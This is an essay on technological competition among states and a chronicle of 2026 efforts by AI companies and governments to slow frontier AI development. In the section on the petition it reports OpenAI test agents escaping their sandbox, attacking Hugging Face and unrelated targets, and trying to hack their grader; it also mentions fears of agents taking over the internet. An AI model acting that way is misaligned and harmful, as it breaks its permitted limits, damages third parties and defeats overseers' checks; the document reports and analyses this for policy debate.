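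Other historians give more weight to resources. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because of land in the Americas and conveniently located coal. World History Commons notes that scholars also disagree about whether other civilisations were "blocked systems" or whether Western competition disrupted their development. Europe's states also had unusually strong merchants and banks, so it is hard to separate the effect of rivalry from that of markets.

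### Milner and Solstad's measurements

In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad looked for the effect of rivalry by following twenty technologies, including railways, ships, telephones, electricity, tractors and computers, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the yearly growth in each technology's use per person, and stopped counting a technology once it became outdated so that a country didn't appear backward for sending fewer telegrams.

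To measure rivalry, they used each state's average share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. They combined these shares into an index of how concentrated power was:

concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where n is the number of states. If five states have 20% each, the index is 0. If one has 60% and the others 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.4, and the index is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. If one state has everything, it is 1. The real figure has varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

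Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the index of concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of use per person from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Use per person doubles in about 16 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. The relationship was about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy.

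Technology also makes states powerful, so the cause could run the other way. Milner and Solstad used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another better than the second one's own past values do alone. Changes in concentration helped predict later adoption, but not the reverse. The relationship also held when they left a country's own power out of its index, and when they dropped steel and energy, which partly measure technology. These checks make reverse causation less likely, but they can't rule out a third factor that affected both.

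Sweden's railways illustrate the mechanism, because fear of other states got them built after attempts to raise private capital had failed. Parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for them, and large landowners opposed them. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Swedish politicians began to worry about what a war among the great powers would mean for Sweden. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The state soon agreed to build the main lines, and by the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

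The statistical evidence is weaker than the main analysis's 82,567 observations suggest. Every country has nearly the same concentration score in a given year, so there are only 188 years to compare, and power shifts slowly. When Milner and Solstad analysed the yearly averages, adjusting for the spread of democracy reduced the estimated effect by over a third. Their *Online Appendix* also tests a measure closer to a count of rivals, the number of different great-power alliances that could command half of the great powers' combined strength. After the same adjustment, this measure had no detectable effect on the yearly averages.

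The study is also about adopting technology, usually from abroad, rather than inventing it. For these twenty technologies, Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention. By their measure, the Cold War was relatively uncompetitive because two states held so much of the world's power, yet those two raced to build hydrogen bombs and reach the Moon. A more even distribution of power among states may speed up the spread of technology in general, but two determined rivals are enough for a race.

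### Societies that took other paths

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collects cases that suggest technology could have developed quite differently. Maas's *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, a large, hierarchical Native American society without writing, and the stick charts that Pacific islanders used to learn navigation. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but not on carts. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a textbook chapter, attributes this to a lack of large animals to pull carts, which would make it a sensible response to local conditions. Maas doubts that such explanations cover all the cases.

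In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas also lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and most of the states that considered or started nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. The list includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which is closer to Perrin's version than to the historians'. Maas acknowledges that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long wait before the technology could make money.

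A common objection is that premodern societies reveal little about modern ones. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought technical change before capitalism looked more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. His view is close to the market claim, since it implies that capitalism made technology follow a predictable path. Maas answers that premodern economies were not static, and that historians can't agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier societies were on the way to one. The surviving record is also biased, because stone monuments outlast wooden ones.

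Maas is right that age alone is a poor reason to ignore a case. But most of these examples show what people built, not whether a rival made them hurry. Cahokia had no contact with Europe or China, so its lack of writing did not put it at a disadvantage against them. Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces groups to adopt what makes their neighbours strong, applies only once the groups meet. Isolated societies can therefore differ from one another even if connected ones race.

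### Does every civilization race?

Not every civilization races. For long periods, Ming China at sea and Tokugawa Japan on land had no rival to race, and they let useful technologies decline even though merchants or ambitious lords would have carried on with them. A single authority in each country could forbid what it disliked without losing to a competitor who allowed it.

But neither could keep competitors away. Portuguese ships reached the Chinese coast in 1513, only 80 years after the last treasure fleet returned. About two centuries passed between the last serious rebellion against the Tokugawa and Perry's arrival, and their government fell within 15 years of his landing. A civilization could probably avoid a race if one authority already ruled all of it when a dangerous technology came within reach and kept ruling until the danger passed, but no government has ever ruled the whole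 world.

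## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

No government rules the whole world, so slowing frontier AI in 2026 depended on competing companies and states. Several of their leaders said they wanted to slow down. They called this pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier AI improves so that safety work can keep up. By early December, there were detailed proposals and some voluntary measures, but no limit that bound more than one company.

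### From a warning to a petition

On 4 June, Anthropic published a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI through "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) highlighted the company's warning that a laboratory that slowed alone might make things worse if less careful rivals carried on.

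Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Stokel-Walker that the warning wasn't a genuine call to slow down. He also thought a slowdown was impossible, even without considering China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down." Only days earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which gave sceptics another reason to treat the warning as publicity.

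In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. But Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

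About a week later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The 1,171 signatories include Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis had suggested an American-led international body with the power to slow the whole industry if necessary.

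OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed it on the same day, although his chief AI scientist had signed it. According to Huxiu, he argued that preaching doom and centralising control over AI posed the greater danger.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and said companies should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

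Amodei had seen little point in pausing in 2023, when an open letter proposed it, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about what could go wrong. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
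2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Giansiracusa had expected less of Musk, but a competitor can praise an essay without giving anything up.

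### The summit and the accord

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). But the leaders set no limits on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they finished without a formal agreement on it. An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

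The next round of talks was due in November. On the 17th, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described them as forthcoming, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the talks took place that month.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump considered "morally binding". It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Amodei called it "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, and said the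 companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

At a product launch on the day of the signing, OpenAI presented tools that could work for longer and with less supervision. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents began attacking outside systems.

### A speed limit needs a measure

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that companies could adopt individually. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and is generally lower for stronger models. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This resembles the rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that pace themselves advance no faster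 than a safety threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but warned that loss alone would be a poor limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, show how much this matters:

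| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among the companies not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Companies could also change their measured loss by adjusting the training setup or the test format. A limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

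These are closer to what people are worried about, but they are also hard to measure. Two days before Pachocki's proposal, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Computing power isn't a reliable substitute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed, according to the Chinese AI news service 机器之心 (2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*).

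On 30 November, between Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply, Amodei asked Congress for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) sets out its five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and would control the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

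### What the companies did

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. It also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported how much of the company's AI research was done by AI, how well it oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power. Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss figures about two weeks after Pachocki had shared OpenAI's, and said he was responding in kind. Laboratories had rarely released such data before.

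The evaluators' first findings were hard for outsiders to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in October judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the missing details could have helped other developers go faster. That may well be true, but without those details, rivals who want proof of restraint have to trust METR.

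Anthropic's most substantial step was to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to work on alignment, which means making the model's goals match what people want. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving and running its models to safety projects. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones.

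Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". It is about an eighth of the shorter period he had said would greatly reduce the risk, and it didn't stop the company from improving models it had already pretrained. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Claude models, dated August, September and November, and the last was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had on sale. In November, OpenAI also had an unreleased model more capable than its GPT-6.2 Astra. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast, so none of this breaks a promise, but it suggests that frontier AI was still advancing quickly after its leading developers had said it should slow down.

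Even so, the delay differs from what Anthropic recommended in June, when it warned against slowing down alone. Nobody outside the company can be sure that it would otherwise have started in November. If the delay was real, the company gave up some time in the race without a promise from any rival. By early December it was too soon to tell whether any other laboratory would do the same.

### The race to the top

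Amodei thinks competition can itself produce restraint, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company known for being careful attracts researchers and customers, and its rivals copy its practices to avoid losing theirs. It also publishes its safety methods, which others can use. Amodei stresses that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe one.

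Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates tell him that they are joining Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that almost every time, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few people told them. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an interest in believing that his own company makes the others safer.

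Some public evidence also suggests that AI companies can follow one another in loosening safeguards as well as in strengthening them. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

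Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. About two weeks after Anthropic agreed to admit them, five other companies signed an accord recommending outside evaluators. The July incident and White House pressure could explain this equally well.

Amodei admits that although the strategy works best for the company in the lead, a company that stays in the lead also speeds up everyone behind it.

If the race to the top works as he describes, it is an advantage of markets. Researchers can put pressure on an AI company because they can leave for a more careful one, which a physicist at a Soviet weapons laboratory could hardly have done.

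### Who would gain from a slowdown

Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a leader keeps its lead if all the companies slow by the same amount. Karpf thinks this is a good reason not to let the industry regulate itself. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom, and he wants regulation to change those incentives. Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His request to Congress is a better answer, because a law would let somebody else decide the pace. A law could still favour companies that can easily afford to comply.

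The foreign ministry's reaction to Amodei's first essay showed that Chinese officials have a similar complaint about countries. In that essay he promises that coordinated pacing won't sacrifice America's lead, and in his second he wants the United States to "hold the line" on restricting chip exports. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to accept second place. China's government objected to the proposal's terms but still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

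Other critics worry that a slowdown would let authoritarian states take the lead. Amodei shares this worry, which is one reason he rejects a complete halt. He expects the American lead and the chip restrictions to leave some room for caution.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that pacing within the United States is not enough without an international deal. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep going at full speed. If American companies stop completely, they lose their lead in six months. If they go at half speed, they lose it in a year, after making six months' progress. Either way, they gain six months for safety work, equal to their lead but well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. They would gain more time if Chinese developers depended on copying American models and so slowed down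 too.

Amodei could reply that domestic measures would make a deal easier to reach. Evaluators who learn how to verify limits inside American companies would know what to look for in Chinese ones. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. But preparing would take time and use up part of the lead.

The law professor Peter Salib has proposed bargaining with China. A bargain would have to leave each country better off than if it kept racing, so the United States would need to offer something China wants. The most obvious candidate is advanced chips, which Amodei does not want to sell. Chips would also help China catch up faster if the agreement collapsed, so the United States would probably have to release them gradually, as inspectors confirmed that both sides were complying. Such an exchange is harder to arrange than an incident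 channel, but it would give China a reason to stay in the agreement even if it didn't trust American intentions.

### The obstacles that participants named

People trying to slow the race complained about investors, customers and commercial rivals, but from July onwards they also named rival countries. The staff petition said that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. If market capitalism were the main cause of the race, these complaints should have been mostly about commercial pressure.

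| Obstacle | Who named it | Could it arise without a market? |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful rivals would carry on | Anthropic in June, the petition in July | Yes, wherever laboratories make separate decisions |
| Commercial incentives | Amodei and Karpf in September | Only in another form, such as competition for state funds |
| Legal barriers to agreements between companies | Amodei in September | Hardly, since a government could give its own laboratories orders |
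| Rival states | The petition in July, Amodei in September | Yes |
| No agreed way to measure or verify restraint | The petition in July, Kaplan in December | Yes |

The legal barrier is the one most clearly specific to a market economy. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to limit output, because such agreements usually raise prices. A joint promise to delay better models could look like a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei therefore said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption could also protect agreements made for profit rather than safety. But an agreement only on testing methods would not slow the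 race.

The evidence about investors is mixed. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to interfere with those decisions. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic is the only company so far to have tested investors with a delay, and its shares rose when it announced the delay two months later, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Shareholders may have thought that a careful company was less likely to suffer an expensive disaster, or that six weeks would make no difference to its profits. They might react differently to a delay of a year, particularly if a competitor overtook the company in that time.
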